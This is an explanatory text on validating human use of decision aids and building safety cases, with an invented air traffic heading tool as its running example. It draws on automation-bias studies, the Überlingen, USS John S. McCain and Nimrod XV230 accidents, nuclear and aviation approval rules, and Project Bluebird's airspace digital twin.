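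Nuclear regulators accept diverse channels but limit how much reliability can be claimed for them. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software rules out claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ by combining four systems that each fail one time in ten. It wants the channels to use different physical quantities where possible, such as temperature in one and pressure in the other. If one of two safety systems uses a computer, the task force recommends considering a simple, non-computerised system for the other.

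In an air traffic centre, the second channel is usually the controller, but she and the tool can fail for the same reasons. Heavy traffic produces the tool's hardest conflicts when she has the least time to check its advice. If the radar position is wrong, both her screen and the tool's calculation are wrong. A safety argument that multiplies the tool's error rate by hers therefore needs evidence of how often she misses the errors the tool actually makes.

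## Evidence that the crew and the aid work together

Measuring how often controllers miss the heading tool's errors requires watching them use it. A good aid and a competent crew can perform badly together because the aid changes what the crew do. For example, a controller who no longer calculates headings has less reason to study the aircraft positions, so she may be slower to notice a wrong heading.

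A trial team can look for five problems in the crew's behaviour.

| Problem | What an observer would see | How to provoke it in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The crew act on wrong output that other instruments contradict, or miss a danger because the aid is silent | Insert a wrong heading, or hide a conflict from the tool |
| Unwarranted distrust | The crew ignore correct output, or act on it late, without having found anything wrong with it | Give several false alarms, then a real one |
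| Loss of practice | People who normally use the aid do the task worse without it than they used to | Switch the aid off and compare the results with earlier ones |
| Unclear modes | Someone believes the equipment is in one state, or under one person's control, when it is not | Change the mode, then ask each person what it is |
| Conflicting instructions | Two sources demand incompatible actions, and the crew hesitate or follow the wrong one | Make another source disagree with the aid |

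### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. It can lead to an omission error, in which the crew miss something because the aid did not flag it, or a commission error, in which they follow wrong advice.

In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave airline crews in a simulator confusing signs of engine trouble. An electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft pointed to the left engine, although the engine instruments showed worse damage to the right one. Of the crews with this checklist, 75 per cent shut down the left engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper checklist. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

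In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator whose automation sometimes failed, for instance by not loading a new altitude. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. Every pilot who received a false engine fire message shut down the engine, although the other indications were normal. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. A trial team should record what the crew look at and do, because interviews afterwards may not reveal what they checked.

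Measuring the effect of the aid itself also requires a comparison group doing the same task without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students and a simplified flying task. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Students have less training than pilots and faced no real consequences for mistakes, but the difference between the two groups is too large to dismiss.

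Pilots do not lose all their skills at the same rate. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. If air traffic controllers are similar, a centre should worry more about whether they can still spot a conflict than whether they can still issue a heading.

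Crews can learn to ignore an aid that gives false alarms, but they do not always do so. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined about 500 conflict alerts from US air traffic centres in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). Nearly half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones, and no less likely to. These controllers could usually see the conflict on radar, so crews that cannot check an alarm may behave differently.

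Fear of blame could push a crew towards either too much trust or too little. Kirwan (2023), in *The Future Impact of Digital Assistants on Aviation Safety Culture*, compared a safety culture questionnaire with the likely effects of AI assistants. He warns that people may expect blame for accepting bad advice, and for rejecting good advice if an accident follows. This is his expert judgement, which he did not test in a trial, but a centre can settle its policy on blame before controllers first use the tool.

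### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

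On average, people and AI together performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This shortfall occurred mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to underperform it when the AI was better.

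MIT Sloan gives one example in which people and an AI together did worse than the AI alone, and another in which they did better than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The people classifying birds were better at the task than the AI, which probably helped them judge when to overrule it.

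A project team can use both comparisons. To find out whether controllers will do better with the heading tool than they do today, the team should compare controllers using the tool with controllers alone. If the safety case relies on the controller's power to reject a heading, the team should compare controllers using the tool with the tool alone.

Suppose the tool gives 1,000 headings, ten of them wrong, and the controller catches eight of those. She also rejects 20 of the 990 correct headings and replaces ten of them with bad ones. That leaves 12 bad headings, compared with ten from the tool alone, because the tool makes so few errors that her own mistakes outweigh the benefit of catching them. A trial that counted only the errors she caught would not show that the tool did better without her.

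The meta-analysis is weak evidence of how large these effects would be in a control room. Many of the experiments used members of the public on short computer tasks, whereas controllers train for years, work in teams and can often wait for more information. The AI systems also predate mid-2023. A team introducing an aid therefore has to measure the effects with that aid and its own crew.

### New displays tested with airline pilots

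Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, tested two kinds of aid with pilots. One was an electronic checklist that carried out a series of steps once the pilot started it. Reitsma estimated that a computer could perform 39 per cent of checklist items, and pilots using the aid finished their checklists faster by about as much as that estimate suggested. Their choices of airport were no worse than those of pilots using the ordinary checklist. But pilots in both groups made decisions without fully understanding some hazards and operating rules, so the comparison does not show that either group decided well.

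The other aid showed how a fault or bad weather limited where the aircraft could go. Thirty-two airline pilots used it in four scenarios. With existing displays, pilots had to work out where dangerous weather was from coordinates in a coded message, and some misread the coordinates and overlooked usable routes. The new displays drew the area on the map. Pilots made better-informed decisions with the new displays, though not necessarily faster ones.

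The displays also coloured airports and areas of airspace according to their condition. Some pilots avoided an airport because of its colour, without finding out what was wrong with it. Reitsma suggests training pilots to check the sources behind the colours, but acknowledges that the extra work could use up the time that automation saves.

### Should the aid explain itself?

A controller whose decision aid shows only "turn left 20 degrees" has to accept the heading on trust or work it out again. If the aid also shows the reason for the turn, she may notice that it has used an old position or overlooked a planned turn. EASA therefore expects developers to consider what explanation the user needs, how detailed it should be and when it should appear.

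An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People given explanations performed no better than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant overall effect of explanations in their meta-analysis.

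Other research suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on how much work it saves. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard maze much easier to check. For the heading tool, a drawing of both aircraft's predicted paths could help in this way because the controller can compare it with the flight plans, which she can't do with a statement that the tool has "high confidence in safe separation".

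A team can test this by inserting correct and incorrect headings and measuring how often controllers accept each. The figures below are invented.

| Version of the tool | Correct headings accepted | Wrong headings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 95% | 30% |
| With explanations | 99% | 45% |

If one heading in 100 is wrong, controllers agree with the aid more often overall when it gives explanations, and they may well prefer that version. However, 50% more wrong headings reach an aircraft. An average acceptance rate or a user satisfaction survey would therefore make the more dangerous version look better.

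### Überlingen: two instructions and no single rule

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS II, a collision avoidance aid. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives this sequence.

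| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend; its TCAS says "climb", and the Boeing's says "descend" |
| 33 | A co-pilot on the Tupolev points out the "climb" advice; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
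| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report by radio that they are descending on TCAS advice |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS tells its crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation, but his instruction might still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS advice might also have prevented it if the Tupolev had climbed.

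The Tupolev crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and the advice from TCAS. The controller could not see that advice because TCAS did not send it to his screen, and TCAS did not take his instruction into account. BFU found the rules for using TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the investigators wrote that the design of TCAS allowed for only one procedure after it gave such advice, which was to follow the advice.

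ICAO now requires pilots to follow TCAS advice even when a controller tells them to do something else. The risk ratios for collision avoidance depend heavily on crews doing so. An air traffic centre needs an equally clear rule for conflicts between its tools, such as when the heading tool recommends a left turn and the separate collision warning recommends a right one. The trial should include that disagreement at peak workload to test whether controllers follow the rule without stopping to discuss it.

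### USS John S. McCain: who has the steering?

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the busy Singapore Strait with the helmsman controlling both the steering and the propellers. The commanding officer ordered the crew to move control of the propellers to the next console. In doing so, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering too, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019).

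The helmsman could not steer from his console and believed the steering had failed, but it was available throughout from the other console. The crew also set the port and starboard throttles differently, which made the ship turn into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision.

The system was in a backup manual mode that let one console take over steering without confirmation at the other. In its usual computer-assisted modes, a safeguard made such a transfer harder. NTSB determined that the probable cause was poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and that the backup mode was a contributing factor. According to its findings, as reproduced by PassageMaker, the touch-screen design also made the errors more likely, and the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations.

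According to gCaptain, the system had worked for years without a major incident while sailors worked around its flaws. That record is little evidence of how a crew will handle a change of modes in a crowded channel. In a validation trial, the team could order the same transfer of steering control in heavy traffic, then freeze the simulator and ask each sailor who has the steering. A wrong answer would alert the team to the problem before anyone is hurt.

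The NTSB recommended using the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and requiring sailors to demonstrate that they could transfer control between all stations. Professional Mariner reports that the Navy planned to begin replacing the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones in summer 2020.

### Running a validation trial

Nuclear regulators have one of the most developed methods for testing people and equipment together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guide, NUREG-0711, to review the human factors work behind a new or modified control room. Under this guide, integrated system validation takes place near the end of the design. Operating crews work through realistic scenarios in the complete control room, and the test team measures whether the plant stays safe.

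The same method would suit the heading tool:

1. **Build a realistic test environment.** The simulator should match the real displays, controls, data and delays. A tool that answers instantly in the simulator but takes four seconds in the control room needs another test.
2. **Choose representative crews.** NUREG-0711 asks for people like those who will use the system, with the normal range of age, skill and experience. It excludes the designers and people who took part in earlier tests of the design. If a centre sends its six keenest controllers, it will learn little about the other sixty.
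3. **Choose the scenarios.** They should include routine work, emergencies, heavy workload, shift changes and failures of the aid. For the heading tool, the failures would include a wrong heading, a frozen display, a missing recommendation and a sudden shutdown.
4. **Fix the measures and pass criteria.** The team should do this before it sees any results. A criterion can come from a safety requirement, from performance with the old equipment or from expert judgement, but the team should record which it used and why.
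5. **Run the trial.** The staff follow a script and do not help. They record what the crew do, how long it takes and what happens to the traffic, then ask about workload and understanding.
6. **Deal with the discrepancies.** Under NUREG-0711, the team must resolve every failed pass criterion before the design is acceptable. It investigates poor results on other measures to find out whether they point to a safety problem.

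One pass criterion might be that the aircraft stay at least the required distance apart. This is necessary, but a controller could meet it by luck after transmitting a wrong heading, so a second criterion should be that she stops the wrong heading before it reaches the pilot. The team should also measure her response time, because assumptions about response times can be badly wrong, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots were for the 737 MAX.

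Suppose three out of 12 controllers read out a heading from a frozen display. The team should look for a cause in the design before recording three human errors and recommending more training. It might find that a frozen display looks exactly like a working one. The developer could then make the software blank the heading when the data stops arriving. The team would repeat the scenario with different controllers, since the first 12 now know what to expect.

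A trial may also overstate how well controllers will catch errors in service, because it presents errors far more often. If the tool gives 30 headings an hour and one in 10,000 is wrong, a controller will meet a wrong heading about once in 333 hours. A four-hour trial with three wrong headings presents errors 250 times as often, and controllers who have just seen one error will look harder for the next. The team can reduce this effect by letting the tool work correctly for a long period first and by reporting each controller's response to her first wrong heading separately.

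### What a small number of crews can show

A nuclear plant may have only five or six crews per reactor. If six crews all pass a scenario, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one crew in ten would fail, evaluators must test 29 crews with no failures, 46 with one failure or 61 with two.

Small trials are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 30 per cent of crews would make a certain mistake, six crews have an 88 per cent chance of revealing it at least once. For a mistake that 5 per cent would make, the chance is 26 per cent. A clean result from six crews therefore suggests that the design has no glaring fault in the scenarios tested, but it cannot support an assumption that crews will correct the aid's errors 9,999 times out of 10,000.

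The team can collect more data from each crew by running several scenarios, but six crews doing ten scenarios each are not equivalent to 60 independent crews.

### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. More automation would make up for the absent pilot. For EASA, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the German Aerospace Centre studied whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

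*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a trial held in September 2024 in an Airbus A350 simulator. Nine crews each flew two scenarios. After a briefing, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger became seriously ill while the weather at the nearest suitable airport worsened. In the other, both hydraulic systems failed, one after the other.

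The pilot flying could call the captain back at any time. The captain then had to wait 15 minutes after the call before touching anything or joining a decision, to allow for sleep inertia (grogginess after waking).

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain. In four of those, the crew later switched airports. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that a runway direction was closed, and found the mistake only when the captain rejoined the discussion.

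Five of the nine captains acted earlier than the waiting rule allowed in the medical scenario, and six did in the hydraulic one, often to help with calculations. None of them had been asleep, so their help may have been sound. In real operations, a newly woken captain might feel the same urge to help but be much less fit to do it.

Pilots also interpreted the same unclear situation very differently in the medical scenario. One called the captain after about 12 minutes, and another waited 38 minutes. Mental workload ratings in the hydraulic failure ranged from near 0 to 10 out of 10.

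Rutten and colleagues state that nine crews are too few for statistical conclusions and that they wanted to identify possible hazards. The trial also had no comparison group of two pilots flying the same scenarios together throughout. One captain who had returned to the cockpit missed the notice and also chose Lisbon at first, so a second pilot does not prevent every mistake. The trial cannot show how much more often lone pilots choose badly, but it shows that the waiting rule would be an unreliable control.

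A separate experiment in an A320 simulator found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. It also found high fatigue in 80 per cent of crews while only one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines these results with surveys and earlier research, and compares what a second pilot does now with the available substitutes.

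| What the second pilot does | What the researchers knew | What evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | In an earlier study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation | A monitoring system that performs as well, including for partial incapacitation |
| Checks the other pilot's decisions | Lone pilots made errors that a joint discussion corrected | Any technical or procedural substitute that covers all decisions |
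| Takes over in an emergency | Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes | Which tasks and decisions a newly woken pilot can safely handle |
| Lets the other pilot leave the seat | People go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, and the planned period was up to 150 minutes | An arrangement that works when the pilot cannot wait |

The manufacturers had said that their aircraft would monitor the pilot and help the crew share information after a rest, but they gave the researchers no details, so the researchers could not estimate how well these systems would work. The trial used a present-day cockpit without these aids, and a manufacturer could fairly object to that. However, the manufacturer has to provide evidence about the aids, because they are the reason for believing that one pilot would be enough.

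EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the proposed operation would be as safe as flying with two pilots. The study did not measure how much more dangerous it would be. EASA's rulemaking will now concentrate on using the new cockpit technology with two pilots. Manufacturers must prove, with data from normal two-pilot flights, that the technology improves safety before EASA will consider removing one pilot from the controls.

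## Assembling the safety case and approving the change

When testing ends, the centre has hazard ratings, code reviews, test results and trial records for its heading tool. None of these shows by itself that controllers can use the tool safely. A safety case connects them in an argument that somebody can accept or reject. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given application in a given operating environment.

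*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tool blanks headings based on old positions". Evidence, such as a test log, establishes a fact, and the argument is the reason that fact supports the claim. Writers tend to leave out the argument because it seems obvious to them. Many teams draw all three as linked boxes using Goal Structuring Notation (Kelly, 2003).

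### A safety case for the heading tool

The top claim in this invented example is that version 3.2 of the heading tool is acceptably safe as an advisory aid in Sector 12.

The claim applies only under the following operating conditions. The radar refreshes every five seconds, and the sector holds no more than 18 aircraft. Every controller has trained with the tool and speaks each instruction herself. Nobody uses the tool for aircraft in an emergency, and the separate collision warning is working.

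| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** the team has found the credible hazards and made each risk tolerable | Hazard log; notes from sessions with controllers, maintainers and the radar supplier | People with different knowledge listed hazards separately, then compared their lists |
| **Software:** version 3.2 blanks old or unsafe headings | Traced requirements; tests of the released version; results on days the model had not seen | A simple checking program limits what the trained model can display |
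| **Crew:** controllers stop enough wrong headings | Simulator trial with 12 controllers; a period of live data that controllers did not act on | Controllers met their first wrong heading after a long run of correct ones |
| **Monitoring:** the centre will notice if performance worsens, and can withdraw the tool | Test of the logging; limits for withdrawal; a switch-off drill | A named person reviews the logs and has authority to act |

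The crew claim needs careful wording because, although all 12 controllers stopped the wrong heading, with so few people the true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If controllers meet a wrong heading about once in 333 hours, as in the earlier trial example, then at that failure rate one could reach an aircraft about once in 1,500 hours. The team therefore has to show that something else would prevent a collision, and relies on the separate collision warning for this.

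### The assumption that would defeat the argument

The team assumed that the tool and the collision warning receive aircraft positions through separate equipment, but last year a maintenance project moved both onto one radar-processing computer. If that computer develops a fault, it may keep sending old positions with new time stamps.

The tool then treats the old positions as current and does not blank the heading, and the collision warning does not trigger. The controller cannot spot the error either, because her screen shows the same old positions. A single fault has disabled the controller's own check and both controls that reduced the collision risk from 3A to 2A on ICAO's example matrix, though every test record in the file may still be accurate.

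Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna describe a sensitivity analysis that could catch this before anyone issues the safety case. Analysts suppose one finding is false and work out how far confidence in the top claim would fall. If it would fall a long way, they check that finding first. Here, an engineer could trace both data feeds to their source.

The maintenance staff could have raised the alarm themselves if they had known that anyone relied on the separation. They might not have known because, according to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, the assumptions in many existing safety cases are implicit and readers are expected to know the context already.

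### Arguing for safety and complying with standards

In US aircraft certification, the FAA decides which regulations apply to a design, and the applicant shows compliance with each. For software, this usually means meeting DO-178C. FAA staff, or company engineers acting under delegated authority, then check the results. The applicant does not have to write one overall argument that the aircraft is safe, because the people who wrote the regulations have already decided what a safe aircraft needs.

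British nuclear operators must make their own case that their operations are safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that a site licence requires an adequate safety case, which must also identify the limits and conditions needed for safe operation. UK military aviation takes a similar approach. The Military Aviation Authority's safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, places responsibility on the operator, who understands the system, instead of relying on prescriptive rules alone.

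Meeting a standard may be only part of the evidence a safety case needs. A UK military working group on ageing aircraft (AAPWG) warns that following ARP 4761, an aerospace safety assessment practice, may not satisfy the military's rule on managing risk. The practice does not by itself fully set out the risks that arise when items of equipment share the same part of an aircraft.

A manufacturer that sells the same aircraft in many countries has good reason to prefer fixed standards, since it knows in advance what work will be enough. Fixed standards also make it easier for a regulator to compare applicants. Safety cases suit operations that differ from one another. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* makes this point about offshore oil, which its author, Peter Wilkinson, regulated in the North Sea. Platforms are often unique and many companies run them, while the US Navy has one fleet with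 only a few classes of nuclear submarine.

In practice, organisations combine the two. The heading tool's safety case would cite compliance with a software standard, then address what the standard could not cover, such as the radar feeds in this building. Both approaches can fail because of a bad assumption, as certification did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What reviewers look for

| Weakness | Example in the heading tool's case | How a reviewer could find it |
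|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | Nobody considered an aircraft crossing into a sector where the tool recommends a conflicting heading | Ask controllers and maintainers for their own lists before reading the team's |
| Evidence from a different version | The trial used version 3.0, which had a different display | Compare the version and settings on every record with the release |
| Circular claim | The risk is tolerable because controllers catch errors, and nobody measured this because the risk was tolerable | Follow each claim down to something that somebody observed or measured |
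| Unstated assumption | The tool and the collision warning have separate radar feeds | Ask what else must be true for the evidence to support the claim |
| Unjustified confidence | "Controllers reject wrong headings", from a trial of 12 people | Compare the wording with the size and conditions of the trial |

Evidence from a different version can still be useful. If only the colour of a menu changed between versions 3.0 and 3.2, a short analysis may be enough to justify applying the trial results to the new version. The team has to write that analysis down so that a reviewer can challenge it.

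### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, after refuelling in flight. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the wider causes, and the government published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) in October. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Designers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

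The aircraft had a safety case, which should have exposed the danger. According to a passage from the review in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books), the safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

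Haddon-Cave found serious failures in all three organisations:

- **BAE Systems** left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, numbered H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
- **The project team** did not read the company's reports carefully before signing them off. It later rated H73 as tolerable. Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Baber, said they had graded an explosion there "improbable" and should have graded it higher.
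- **QinetiQ** signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

The file therefore appeared to have passed two further checks after the manufacturer's, although neither reviewer had properly examined it. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss could have helped, but they took no part in writing the case. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that very few of them even knew the case existed.

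The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, but for about 20 of those it did not have the permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF had used the fleet more intensively since the late 1990s. Its record was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed to the many people involved who assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

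He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Investigators could not be certain how the fuel escaped, partly because most of the wreckage disappeared, but his conclusion does not depend on the exact route. A competent inspection should have found that fuel could leak beside a very hot duct, where there was no means of putting out a fire. He also blamed the original design, and budget cuts and reorganisations that distracted the ministry from safety.

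Haddon-Cave recommended short safety cases written in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later reviewed and rejected the risk case. In 2017 Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, but he warned against diagrams that were yards long and gave "false comfort in complexity".

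### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Nancy Leveson (2011), a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people writing such an argument will look for supporting evidence and give too little weight to other evidence. She would rather they try to show that the system is unsafe. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and do little to make the system safe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that keeping this bias out of a safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible.

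Wilkinson accepts that the bias is a problem and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously. Because Leveson gave no source, he also disputes her statement that accident rates were much higher in some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil. His reply is convincing only where the challenge actually happens, and having an independent adviser did not ensure that on the Nimrod programme.

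Compliance with standards does not obviously avoid this bias. Discussing Leveson's criticism in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who check US aircraft designs under delegated authority would not have the same bias.

Another reply is to make authors search for objections as they write. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that outside reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. It recommends recording every serious doubt, called a defeater, and how the team resolved it. The team can also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false.

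*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a log showing that the heading tool displayed a heading based on an old position. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that testers checked the tool's clock against itself. The team would need to correct the software in the first case and design a better test in the second. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that if the team cannot remove a doubt, it may have to treat that doubt as a residual risk, which somebody must accept before the system goes into use.

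Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases make operations safer than the alternatives do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found in *Safety Cases* that the main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and that most other safety activities lack good evidence too. A centre can at least test its own review process cheaply, for example by inserting five known errors into a copy of the safety case and counting how many the reviewers find.

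### The digital twin of UK airspace

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of the upper airspace controlled from London. The twin is a simulation that uses real radar, flight and weather data, and researchers use it to train and test AI agents that direct air traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) outlines an assurance case for the twin. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can support other kinds of claim. This one covers accuracy and realism and leaves safety for later work.

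The top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. It depends on 11 claims about the incoming data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the AI agents. Keane and colleagues present detailed evidence for two of the more specific claims that support these 11.

The first is that GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, can create the practice traffic that a user requests. The tests varied the number of aircraft from two to 30, along with the number of routes and other features. GPT-5 reached the pass mark of 100 per cent after a program pointed out its errors and let it try again, and came close without that help. This is good evidence for simple requests, as long as the same program also checks the traffic in normal use. More complicated requests are hard to check automatically, so controllers would have to judge the results by eye.

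The other claim is that the twin reproduces how Boeing 737-800s descend. The researchers compared simulated descents with recorded flights kept out of the training data. On one measure, the simulated and real times to the bottom of the descent differed by about 32 seconds. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute covers about 1,000 feet in that time, which is the usual vertical separation between aircraft. An error of that size may not matter when training an agent, but it could matter a great deal in a tool that separates real aircraft.

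The researchers set no pass mark for this comparison. At first they went by whether the results looked similar and whether their own model was improving. A reviewer can therefore see how large the difference is, but not whether the claim has passed.

The twin also does not yet simulate holding patterns, or instructions that take effect only when an aircraft reaches a certain point. It treats an instruction to fly at or above a speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Its model of aircraft performance was trained on flights between July and September 2019, which provide little information about winter. It is unclear whether the twin and an AI agent can be assured separately, since they may behave unexpectedly together.

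Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. They describe their work as a map of the evidence still needed. The Nimrod safety case also had open hazards, but its authors hid how many. If a centre used the twin to test its heading tool, it would have to copy any relevant gaps into the tool's own safety case.

### When an operator may approve a change itself

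Most regulators let operators approve some changes on their own, because examining every small change would leave regulators little time for the dangerous ones.

For US nuclear power stations, the rule is 10 CFR 50.59. It covers changes to the plant or procedures described in the station's safety analysis report, which supports its operating licence. The operator needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if the change alters the technical specifications, which are part of the licence, or would do any of the following:

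- increase, by more than a minimal amount, the frequency of an accident already analysed or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
- increase the consequences of either by more than a minimal amount
- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from an evaluation method in the report that supports the design or safety analysis.

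An operator could probably add a screen that plots a tank's level from existing data, if the crew's procedures do not depend on it. Replacing two separate control systems with one computer is different because a software fault could disable both at once, which may be a malfunction with a new result. The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change it approves under the rule and sends the commission a summary at least every two years.

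The rule determines who must approve a change, not whether the change is wise. A change that needs an amendment may still be safe. An executive order of May 2025 required the commission to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026, so operators should check the current text.

European air traffic providers have less freedom at the start, because Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires them to notify their regulator of any planned change to their functional system. The regulator decides whether to review the change based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the safety argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A centre introducing its first trained model to help separate aircraft should expect a review, and it then cannot use the tool until the regulator approves the argument. If the regulator chooses not to review the change, the centre must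 still complete the safety case and decide for itself whether to approve the change.

The FAA treats adding an aid to a US cockpit as a minor change if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as a major change otherwise. A major change needs an amended or supplemental type certificate.

### Signing for the residual risk

Somebody in the operating organisation must accept the remaining risk, even when a regulator has approved the change. As in the US Navy's submarine programme, the person who accepts it should not be the one responsible for delivering the project on time. In the air traffic centre, the head of operations, who can stop the operation, could sign to accept the heading tool's remaining risk.

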